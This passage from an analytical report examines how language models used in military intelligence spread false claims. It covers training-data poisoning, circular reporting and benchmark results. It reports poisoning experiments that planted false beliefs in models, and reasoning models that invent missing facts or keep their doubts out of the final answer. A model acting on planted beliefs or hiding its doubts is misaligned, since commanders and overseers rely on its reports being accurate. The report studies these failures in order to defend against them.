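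Experiments with false facts are closer to what a staff would worry about. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of the facts when trained on one document per fact, 28% with 100 documents per fact, and only 32% with 500.

Direct questions may not reveal that a model has absorbed false material. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. They often left out the false number, so a tester who checked only for that number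 could have passed them. The claim appeared most often in public briefings, in seven of nine.

The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, about 11,000 times the share in the gibberish experiment. Tian and Rizoiu therefore show the kind of damage such posts could do, but they don't show how easily an adversary could cause it.

States can also influence models through the ordinary output of media they control. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training collection to state-coordinated media. They then trained an older open model further on this kind of material. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. In 75.3% of comparisons, human judges rated commercial models' answers about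 China as more favourable in Chinese than in English. An analyst who asks in the local language, hoping for better local sources, may therefore get a more slanted answer.

### False claims from the Iran war

The first days of the 2026 war with Iran show what an analyst's collection tool might pick up. The Debrief's *Disinformation Surges Online as Iran War Fuels Viral False Claims* reports that pro-Iranian accounts posted that four ballistic missiles had hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and that AI-generated pictures showed the ship on fire. US Central Command replied that Iran had fired at the carrier but that the missiles "didn't even come close". Other accounts presented a real October 2024 picture of a fire in Tel Aviv as new. Central Command also denied a rumour that an American F-15E had crashed in Iran. That rumour was easier to believe because Kuwait's air defences had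 recently shot down three F-15Es by mistake.

Suppose a tool collects twenty posts about the carrier and a model summarises them as "Four ballistic missiles hit the Abraham Lincoln." Like a summary that repeats an observer's miscount, this sentence is faithful to its sources but false. Retrieval grounding does not help, because a reader who follows the citation will find a real post that makes the same claim.

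Attributing a claim to its source removes much of the danger. "Pro-Iranian accounts claim that four missiles hit the carrier" is faithful to the source and true, and the reader can see whom to doubt. But the next summary may drop the attribution, as it may drop any caveat. Where a caveat appears also matters. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

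An American staff can easily check whether its own carrier is on fire, but it would have much more trouble checking a false claim about the range of a new Iranian missile.

### Defences

The simplest defence is a list of websites that the search must skip. GDI tried a list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample was too small for this result to be conclusive.

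One reason may be that the same claims appear elsewhere. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), people read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported common Kremlin narratives. Only 35% of the supporting pages came from sites on a list of known propaganda sites. Of the rest, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. Some of these were opinion pieces, such as a German newspaper commentary on sanctions, so a supporting page from an unlisted site is not necessarily a planted falsehood.

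Blocking can also hide enemy claims that are useful to intelligence analysts. An analyst may need to know that Russia announced the capture of Volnoye even if it never happened. Source ratings suit this work better because the tool can keep the page and show a warning beside it. Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe the credibility of their sources. But a rating for a whole outlet misses the same pages that a blocklist misses. Judging each page by its content did better in Tonneau and colleagues' test, where GPT-5.4 found 69% of the pages that supported a narrative and was right about 73% of those it flagged. Smaller models often mistook discussion of a narrative for support.

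Lists and ratings in the search tool do not change what a model has already learned, so its developer has to filter the training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes excluding blacklisted websites and filtering Russian text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. A military that buys a commercial model can ask the supplier what it filtered, but cannot easily filter the training text itself.

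If the tool records when a picture first appeared online, it can catch recycled material, for example by showing that the Tel Aviv fire happened long before the war. Checking dates can also show that a claim about a village is newer than the last independent report from there. It would not have exposed the pictures of the burning carrier, which were new.

The best defence is corroboration by a different collection method, such as satellite imagery or intercepted communications. More websites may only be copies of the first one. The value of any piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false:

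odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

In an invented example, a military staff estimates a 30% chance that a village has fallen. The enemy would announce its capture 95% of the time if it had fallen and 60% of the time if it had not. The announcement therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the chance to 40%. A satellite then photographs enemy vehicles in the village centre. If that would happen 70% of the time after a capture and 5% of the time otherwise, the photograph multiplies the odds by 14 and raises the chance to about 90%.

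The second step is reliable only if the enemy has not staged the vehicles to support its announcement. Satellites and drones are also scarce, so a staff can check only a few claims this way and has to choose the ones that a decision depends on.

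## How model-written text returns as apparent confirmation

Corroboration works only if the new evidence has a different origin from the old. Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one claim reaches them through several channels and they mistake it for independent confirmation. The problem is older than language models, but they can speed it up and make it harder to notice.

### Uranium from Niger

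In October 2001 the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A report in February 2002 added details, including the supposed text of the agreement. Both reports relied on the same foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons repeated the claim.

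France had also concluded that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. According to the Senate's 2004 report, the US government learned on 4 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, that the French had based their initial assessment on documents that the Americans also had. Talking Points Memo, a news site that quotes this finding, argues that the Italian and French reports and most of the American suspicions came from the same papers. The papers were forgeries, and one of them dated a meeting Wednesday, 7 July 2000, which was a Friday.

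Three governments therefore seemed to have evidence, but most of it came from one set of forged documents. Britain may have had other evidence. An official inquiry found in 2004 that the British government had credible intelligence from several sources that Iraqi officials had sought uranium from Niger in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*. A claim spread by circular reporting can still have some independent support, so analysts have to trace each report to its origin before they discount it.

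The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of sources. Before the 2003 Iraq war, almost 100 US reports on mobile biological weapons plants came from a single informant, code-named Curveball. Investigators later found no evidence that the plants had existed.

### The same circle with a model in it

Suppose someone on an intercepted call says a warehouse is full of fuel. A model summarises the call and writes that the warehouse holds rocket fuel. An analyst approves the draft and stores it as an ordinary report, without recording that a model wrote it. As with the report on the Chinese ship, the standard format makes the claim look like an analyst's own work.

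Ten days later, an analyst in another command queries a retrieval tool about the warehouse. The tool retrieves the stored report and generates the sentence, "Reporting indicates that the site supplies missile units." The analyst puts this sentence into a new report with its own number and date. A planner who searches the archive now finds reports from two commands and counts them as two sources, although nobody on the call mentioned rockets or missiles.

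People who copy from one another often leave traces, such as a repeated phrase or spelling mistake. But a model rewords what it retrieves, so software that looks for matching text may find nothing. The endnotes may not help either, because citing the stored report satisfies Directive 206 if the analyst in the other command has no access to the intercept.

No agency appears to have published how often this happens in intelligence archives. An inspector could estimate the rate by taking judgments that cite two or more reports, some of them from before 2023, and tracing every report to its original collection.

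### What a repeated report is worth

Suppose the planner initially gives the rocket-fuel claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report like the first one is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 4:

one report: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 31%

two reports, counted as independent: 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, a probability of 64%

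The extra report has moved the claim from "unlikely" to "likely" on the directive's scale. A third copy would raise the estimate to 88%, which is "very likely".

The mistake is in the second 4. Once the first report is in the archive, the value of the next one is

P(second report | first report, claim true) / P(second report | first report, claim false)

The retrieval tool would have repeated the stored report whether or not the report was right. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and the correct answer is still 31%.

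A repeated report can be worth slightly more if its writer checked something. Suppose the analyst looked at a satellite picture and had a 20% chance of dropping the claim if it was false, but only a 5% chance if it was true. The claim would then be 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, times as likely to be repeated if true as if false, and the probability that it is true would rise to 35%.

### Asking a second model

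Staff might try to confirm a claim by asking the model again or asking a different model. If the claim rests on a false intercept, neither check can reveal that. Agreement is at best evidence that the models read the intercept correctly, and it is weaker evidence than it seems because models make many of the same mistakes.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is the weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers were the same, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, answered 48 of the questions ten times each and was wrong on 36% of those that met the same 80% threshold. These were hard multiple-choice questions, and some of the agreement came from the position of the options,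 so the error rates would be different for intelligence questions.

Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

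Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

This makes it possible to redo the warehouse calculation. Suppose each of two models accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so one model's acceptance multiplies the odds by 4, just as the report did. If their mistakes on true claims have the same correlation, the same formula gives the share of true claims that both accept.

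| Correlation between errors | Both accept a true claim | Both accept a false claim | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 4% | 64% |
| 0.39 | 70% | 10% | 43% |
| 0.77 | 76% | 16% | 34% |
| 1 (identical) | 80% | 20% | 31% |

The two middle values are averages from real tests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence followed from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is closer to intelligence work than judging sentence pairs is. However, the forecasting study measured the size of errors instead of counting right and wrong answers, so its figure fits the table only roughly.

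Adding more models helps very little. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent models with the same accuracy. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed about many items, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings.

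Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. But the problems were not multiple-choice, so models that all failed may still have given different answers, and that disagreement would warn a user that something was wrong.

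The evidence for the common advice to use models from different companies is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The whole panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still did better than any single member. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best model's 90.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. A staff that wants a second model should therefore look first for an accurate one.

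Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The user asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. In written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check cannot distinguish from correct agreement.

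### Whether search favours model-written text

The rocket-fuel claim spreads only if a tool retrieves the report that contains it. Some search systems make this more likely because they rank model-written text above human text with the same meaning.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 search models on 14 collections that contained human passages and model-written versions of them. The five search models trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured the model-written versions in nearly every collection. The other eight gave mixed results, and some strongly favoured human text. When Huang and colleagues trained three of these eight on such examples, all three shifted towards model-written text.

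The search models' preference for model-written text probably comes from their training examples, in which the passages people had marked as relevant tended to be smoother and more predictable than the rest. The search models apparently learned to treat smoothness as a sign of relevance, which favors model-written text because it tends to be smooth too. Choosing the training examples more carefully reduced the preference, as did removing the part of each passage's numerical representation that reflected it.

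Nobody appears to have published such a test on intelligence reports. The effect could be stronger there, because raw reports are often terse and full of abbreviations, while model summaries are fluent. A search of an archive that holds both an interpreter's notes and a model's summary of them might return the summary first. An agency can test its own search tool by storing such pairs and counting how often the summary ranks higher.

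### Marking where a claim came from

The best-documented labelling practice is at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency puts a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around products made without human hands, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Software fills in the label, which shows which steps were automatic, such as interpreting the image or sending out the product. Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 intelligence agencies to do this routinely.

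NGA's label would have prevented the first mistake in the warehouse case, storing a model's draft as ordinary analysis. It might not have prevented the next one, because somebody who copies one sentence out of a labelled product can leave the label behind. Whitworth described the labelled products as entirely machine-generated, so it is unclear how NGA marks a report that an analyst and a model wrote together. The agency did not release the template.

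A mark on each claim would last longer. For the rocket-fuel claim, the mark would record the intercept's number, the model that summarised it and the analyst who approved the summary. Any tool that reused the claim would have to copy the mark. Software could then count original items instead of reports, and the planner would see that both reports came from one intercept.

Such marks would also make corrections easier. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) warned that an Iraqi informant was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and by July analysts were using his information again. The Senate intelligence committee's *Niger Conclusions* found that by July 2004 neither the CIA nor the DIA had published a correction to its uranium assessments for readers outside the agency. If every claim carried a mark, software could find each later report that relied on a withdrawn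 claim.

Marks fail when an analyst retypes a sentence or when a partner conceals its source. In the Niger case, each service would probably have given the same forged papers its own file number. Partners also need common rules. Wentling (2026), in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, reports that in May 2026 NATO still lacked the policies it needed to share AI-generated intelligence.

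### Separate storage, original sources and detectors

An agency can also keep AI-written products in a separate store that retrieval tools do not search by default. This prevents model-written text from returning as apparent confirmation, even if the search system prefers such text. But it depends on marking the products correctly, and it becomes impractical once models help to draft most reports, since nearly the whole archive would go into the separate store. A more practical approach would be to have tools search raw collection first and present finished reports, whether written by people or models, as interpretation rather than further evidence.

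Links to the original collection let an analyst check where a claim came from and whether it is right. The forged Niger papers reached the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA's Iraq nuclear analysts did not obtain copies for several months. The committee found that even then, analysts at the CIA and DIA did not examine them carefully enough to see the obvious problems. International nuclear inspectors recognised the forgery almost as soon as they received copies. Secrecy rules will often stop an analyst from opening the original, but software could still compare the identification numbers behind two reports and reveal only whether they match.

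An agency might check old, unmarked reports with software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Such detectors rely on patterns in the wording, which an analyst's edits or a second model's paraphrase can change. Their mistakes also add up in a large archive. Suppose models wrote 1,000 of 10,000 reports, and a detector catches 80% of the model-written reports and wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It will catch 800 model-written reports, miss 200, and wrongly flag 450 human-written ones, so 36% of its flags will be false. Even a perfect detector would not flag a report that an analyst typed by hand, repeating the rocket-fuel claim from a model's summary.

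## Whether reasoning models invent less

Most leading models are now reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many products let users choose how much the model writes first, a setting called reasoning effort. On some tasks, the evidence shows that models invent less when they reason first, as a staff might expect, but on others it shows little effect or even more invention.

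### What reasoning training changes

In this training, a developer usually gives the model problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics or programming problems, and rewards the attempts that end correctly. The model learns to write steps that lead to right answers, such as splitting up a problem or checking a result a second way. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use a number from one step in the next. A model with tools can also stop to search a document collection or run a calculation.

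The same training can increase false content in two ways. First, reasoning models may make more claims. If a short answer makes five claims and 10% are false, it contains 0.5 false claims on average. A longer answer with twelve claims, 8% of them false, contains 0.96 on average, even though each claim is more likely to be true. Second, the reward may encourage guessing, as ordinary benchmarks do. If the developer rewards only correct solutions, a model gets no reward for replying that the answer is not in the documents.

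### From o3 to the current models

In April 2025, OpenAI reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the technical and safety report accompanying the models, that both invented more than the older o1 when answering questions about people. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more correct claims and more false ones. The result shows that a stronger reasoning model can invent more than a weaker one, but it does not show that reasoning causes invention, because o1 was also a reasoning model.

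OpenAI later reported lower rates for GPT-5. A model can lower its error rate by knowing more or by declining to answer more often. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA figures, GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, mainly because it declined to answer more than half of the questions. It also declined about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge. On that test, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave matching descriptions for 38.8% of the subjects, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined far more often.

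Any useful score therefore has to separate right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, did this with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The models had no documents or search tools, and the instructions told them to decline rather than give a wrong answer. The test reports three numbers:

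accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not get right, so a staff officer cannot read it as the chance that a given answer is wrong. For four models, the difference between the rate and that chance is large. The GPT-5 and Haiku figures come from Jackson and colleagues, and the Fable figures from a September report by Artificial Analysis (2026). The Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models had mastered. Shares that Artificial Analysis did not publish follow from the formulas above.

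| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (revised test) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Haiku's hallucination rate was about a third of GPT-5's, but its answers were wrong slightly more often because it could answer so few questions correctly. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is nearly as high as GPT-5's was, but its answers are wrong less than half as often because it can answer many more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon can answer a fairly broad range of questions and readily declines others. Compared with Fable 5.1, which gets 68% of the same revised test right and about 22% wrong, Carbon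 gives somewhat fewer correct answers and less than half as many wrong ones. A staff that can look up whatever the model declines to answer should usually prefer a model that behaves like Carbon.

Developers can evidently change this behaviour a great deal. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By autumn 2026 another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate on the revised test, at 4%. Argon's index was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate alone proves little, since the lowest on the original test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

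Other new models have become more likely to guess. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain. Fable 5.1 got about 1.8 percentage points more questions right than Fable 5 and about 1.8 points more wrong, so its index did not change.

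Most of these comparisons are between reasoning models, so they provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. In one comparison from the 2025 results, though, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model without reasoning training, had a better index than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer reasoning model that was stronger on general tasks.

### Questions that have no answer

A cleaner test compares a reasoning model with the model it was built from. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some lack a necessary detail. Several sets of mathematics and science problems had their background deleted, leaving only the final question. A military equivalent would ask how long a company's fuel will last, giving the number of vehicles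 and the fuel each burns per hour but not how much fuel the company has.

Two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. In one example, s1.1 made up the missing information and used it to solve the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, it answered more of the ordinary questions correctly but abstained just as often or less. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

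They suspected that rewarding definite answers was the cause. Evidence from a separate series of models, whose developer had released a copy after each stage of training, gave this some support. Abstention generally improved in the early stages and dropped after the stage that rewarded checkable answers.

An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them wrongly decline many more questions. This result is more encouraging than Moon's, in which small models abstained more when offered the option but ignored the stated confidence threshold. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubted that an instruction could teach a model to weigh evidence.

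The 24% figure describes open models from 2025 and should not be applied to current ones. In the main engineering tests by Yang and Wang, Claude Opus 5 often accepted impossible designs, but two newer models rejected them all. Rejecting an impossible design differs somewhat from noticing a missing fact, because the design problem contains everything needed to find the fault. Still, these results and the Gemini results together suggest that weak abstention comes from particular training methods rather than from reasoning itself.

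### More effort on planning briefs

The closest evidence on staff work comes from MA-Bench, the test in which models wrote mission analysis briefs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran five models at low and high reasoning effort on all ten crises. GPT-5.6 graded the briefs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded them again as a check.

| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Change | Change with Gemini as judge |
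|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.338 | 0.417 | +0.079 | +0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.415 | +0.024 | +0.053 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.451 | 0.469 | +0.018 | −0.006 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.459 | 0.467 | +0.008 | −0.030 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.367 | 0.362 | −0.005 | −0.018 |

No score changed by more than 0.08, and with Gemini as judge, three of the five models did worse at high effort. High effort also took much more computation. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort, about one sentence, and 3,533 at high effort. It scored 0.485 at medium effort, higher than at low or high effort.

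Even Sonnet 5's gain may come from longer briefs rather than better thinking. At high effort its briefs averaged 2,321 words, up from 1,584, and a longer brief has room for more of the required points. The other models' briefs grew by only 2% to 11%.

The published comparison covers the overall score, which mostly reflects omissions, so it does not show whether extra reasoning reduced errors such as listing an unconfirmed report among the known facts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released every brief with its marks, so anyone could check.

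### Legal limits and missing information

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of tactical decisions, gives a somewhat better result for reasoning. It uses 136 scenarios built from conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Nine models recommended what to do in each scenario. Military law experts wrote checklists based on the law of war, and three language models checked the recommendations against them.

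Five of the nine models could run with reasoning on or off. The table shows how often their decisions broke a legal constraint.

| Model | Violations without reasoning | Violations with reasoning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0% | 5.5% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 11.5% | 8.5% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% | 10.9% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.0% | 15.5% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.5% | 57.6% | 6% |

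Reasoning reduced violations by between a quarter and a third for the four large models. This is useful, but Li and colleagues overstate the benefit when they call reasoning a "highly effective" safeguard, especially for the small Qwen model, where more than half of the decisions still broke the law. Tactical quality, scored from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.02 on average.

Li and colleagues think reasoning helps because the model writes down the legal limits, such as whether a building is a protected site, before it recommends a strike. They suggest that a short instruction to list three legal constraints first could give a similar benefit with little extra computation, but they did not report testing that instruction separately. The gain may also have come partly from judges giving credit for legal language. Li and colleagues write that the written checks reduced violations even when they did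 not fundamentally change the tactical choice, which is hard to explain if the choice itself broke the law.

The researchers also removed sentences from the scenarios at random. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 with full information to 0.74 with 40% of it missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions lowered scores more than omissions did, and Claude's dropped to 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40% of the tactical details. The models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. When the text left out terrain and civilians, they often just compared troop numbers, and when reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other.

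Some of this decline was unavoidable, since a human planner would also choose worse targets after losing half the briefing, but no people took the test, so there is no human decline to compare it with. The scoring gave points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops, but none for saying that there was too little information to decide. A model that sensibly asked for another reconnaissance flight could therefore have scored badly. The scores measure how much worse the recommendations became, but not how many false statements they contained.

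Small models lost much more when Li and colleagues compressed them, storing each of a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut Phi-3 Mini's tactical score from 0.22 to 0.12. Qwen3.5-4B's legal compliance fell from 38.5% to 14.5%, a drop about six times as large as the same model's gain from reasoning. A unit with only a laptop would probably gain more from running an uncompressed or larger model than from turning on reasoning. The uncompressed small models already took about half a minute per decision on a gaming laptop, and longer reasoning would add to that.

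The test also shows why a refusal is not always an abstention. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario based on post-Soviet conflicts with similar violence. The commercial models apparently refused because of the topic, regardless of whether the evidence was sufficient.

### Whether an analyst can audit the reasoning

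A model's written reasoning looks like an analyst's working notes, and a reviewer may take it as proof of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it reflects what produced the answer, which is different from a summary being faithful to its documents. A model generates its reasoning the same way it generates any other text, so there is no guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

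In several of the tests above, models' answers did not match their reasoning. In AbstentionBench, models often expressed doubt about a question in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer, so an analyst who reads only the answer misses that warning. Yang and Wang found a similar mismatch when Claude Opus 5 accepted impossible designs even though its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

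The written record can also leave out information in the model's internal numbers, and an analyst who reads only the text would miss it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models showed internal signs of recognising that a problem was unsolvable, but failed to say so and decline to answer.

Flagging every answer whose reasoning contains doubt would catch some errors but would also raise false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning as well as the answer, it misclassified more proper answers as abstentions. The problem was worst for models such as s1.1, which had learned to write "Wait" and criticise their own work at length.

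An analyst can still check the parts of the reasoning that refer to something outside it, by repeating a calculation, comparing a quotation with the cited document, or looking up a claimed search in the software's log. But if the model writes "I gave little weight to the informant because of his mixed record", no document can show whether it weighed the evidence that way.

A staff could test whether an informant's mixed record influenced a model's judgment by running the request several times with that record and several times with a good one. If the model reaches the same judgment equally often in both cases, the record probably had little influence, even if it appears as a factor in the model's reasoning. No public study appears to have done this with intelligence assessments or staff estimates, so an agency should not file a model's reasoning as evidence of how a judgment was made.

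### Which staff tasks benefit

**Calculation** benefits most from reasoning because the model can write down and check each intermediate result, and the problem contains all the information it needs. In the clearest example, mentioned earlier, GPT-5 multiplied far more accurately with long reasoning than with very little. A calculator protects against the same errors with less computation, so reasoning is most useful for setting up the calculation.

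Thinking for longer improves recall little, because it cannot recover a fact the model never learned. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra an index of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up, while Claude Opus 5 scored 35 at its second-highest level and 37 at its highest. Knowledge seems to depend more on model size. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) observed a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models with downloadable weights, which is consistent with what Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references.

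Models can use search to find facts they lack. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55% on questions that required searching and by 35% on questions answered from memory. The two models differ in many ways, so reasoning cannot be assumed to explain the whole improvement. Both also had an 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Pro could answer more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was no more likely to decline to answer when it lacked the facts.

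**Inference** gave mixed results, with fewer legal violations in WARBENCH but almost no change in MA-Bench. The instructions may explain part of the difference. The MA-Bench prompt already listed the twelve parts of a mission analysis, so every model had a checklist even at low effort. In WARBENCH, writing out the legal limits may have given the models a checklist they otherwise lacked. Large models could probably state most of the rules but sometimes failed to apply them, which a reminder can fix. A reminder can't supply the judgment needed to predict which decision a commander will face in ten days, and such judgments have no simple right answer that a developer could reward in training.

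Whether a model declines to answer depends on how its developer trained it. Neither the label "reasoning model" nor a high score on other tasks predicts whether it will decline, so a staff should test this directly with questions that the staff's own documents cannot answer.

There seems to be no public test that compares how much content models invent with reasoning on and off when they translate intercepts, answer doctrine questions from retrieved manuals, condense assessments without losing caveats, or perform some of the other steps in preparing information for a commander. In WARBENCH, Li and colleagues tested reasoning with complete scenarios but did not report whether it helped when reports were missing or contradicted each other, a condition that matters in war. Reasoning might help a model detect the contradiction, or it might produce a longer and more convincing argument for whichever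 report the model happened to choose.

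## Human checking under time pressure

Organisations that use language models mostly rely on people to catch fabricated output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 74% of 86 deployed systems depended primarily on human evaluation. How many errors people catch depends on how much time they have and whether they still expect to find any.

### What a full check costs

Suppose a model writes, "Six trucks carried fuel north across the bridge at dawn on 3 May." A checker has to split this sentence into separate claims, because it could be right about the trucks and wrong about the fuel. For each claim, the checker finds the passage in the cited source and judges whether it supports the claim as worded. The checker then reads the sources for anything important the model left out. This last step is the easiest to skip, and *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical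 notes, reports that omissions may be especially hard to find.

A staff paper with 40 claims takes two hours to check at three minutes per claim. Whether the model has saved any time depends on how long the paper would have taken to write by hand:

time saved = time to write by hand − time to produce the draft − claims × minutes per claim

If an officer needs three hours to write the paper, and the model's draft takes ten minutes to produce and two hours to check, using the model saves 180 − 10 − 120 = 50 minutes. If the officer could have written it in 90 minutes, using the model takes 40 minutes longer. This calculation slightly understates the time the model saves, because somebody should also check a paper that a person wrote, although a person who writes from the sources has at least read them.

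Medicine offers some measurements. Dartmouth researchers analysed more than 146,000 messages between patients and doctors and found that AI-drafted replies could sometimes add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts a model wrote for them, and the unused drafts added to what they had to read.

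The work of correcting a model's errors may also fall on someone other than the person who saved time by using it. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, warns in *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that users need to know a subject well to catch a model's errors, and that managers end up correcting poor AI-written work. A junior officer might save an hour on a draft that the operations officer then spends two hours fixing.

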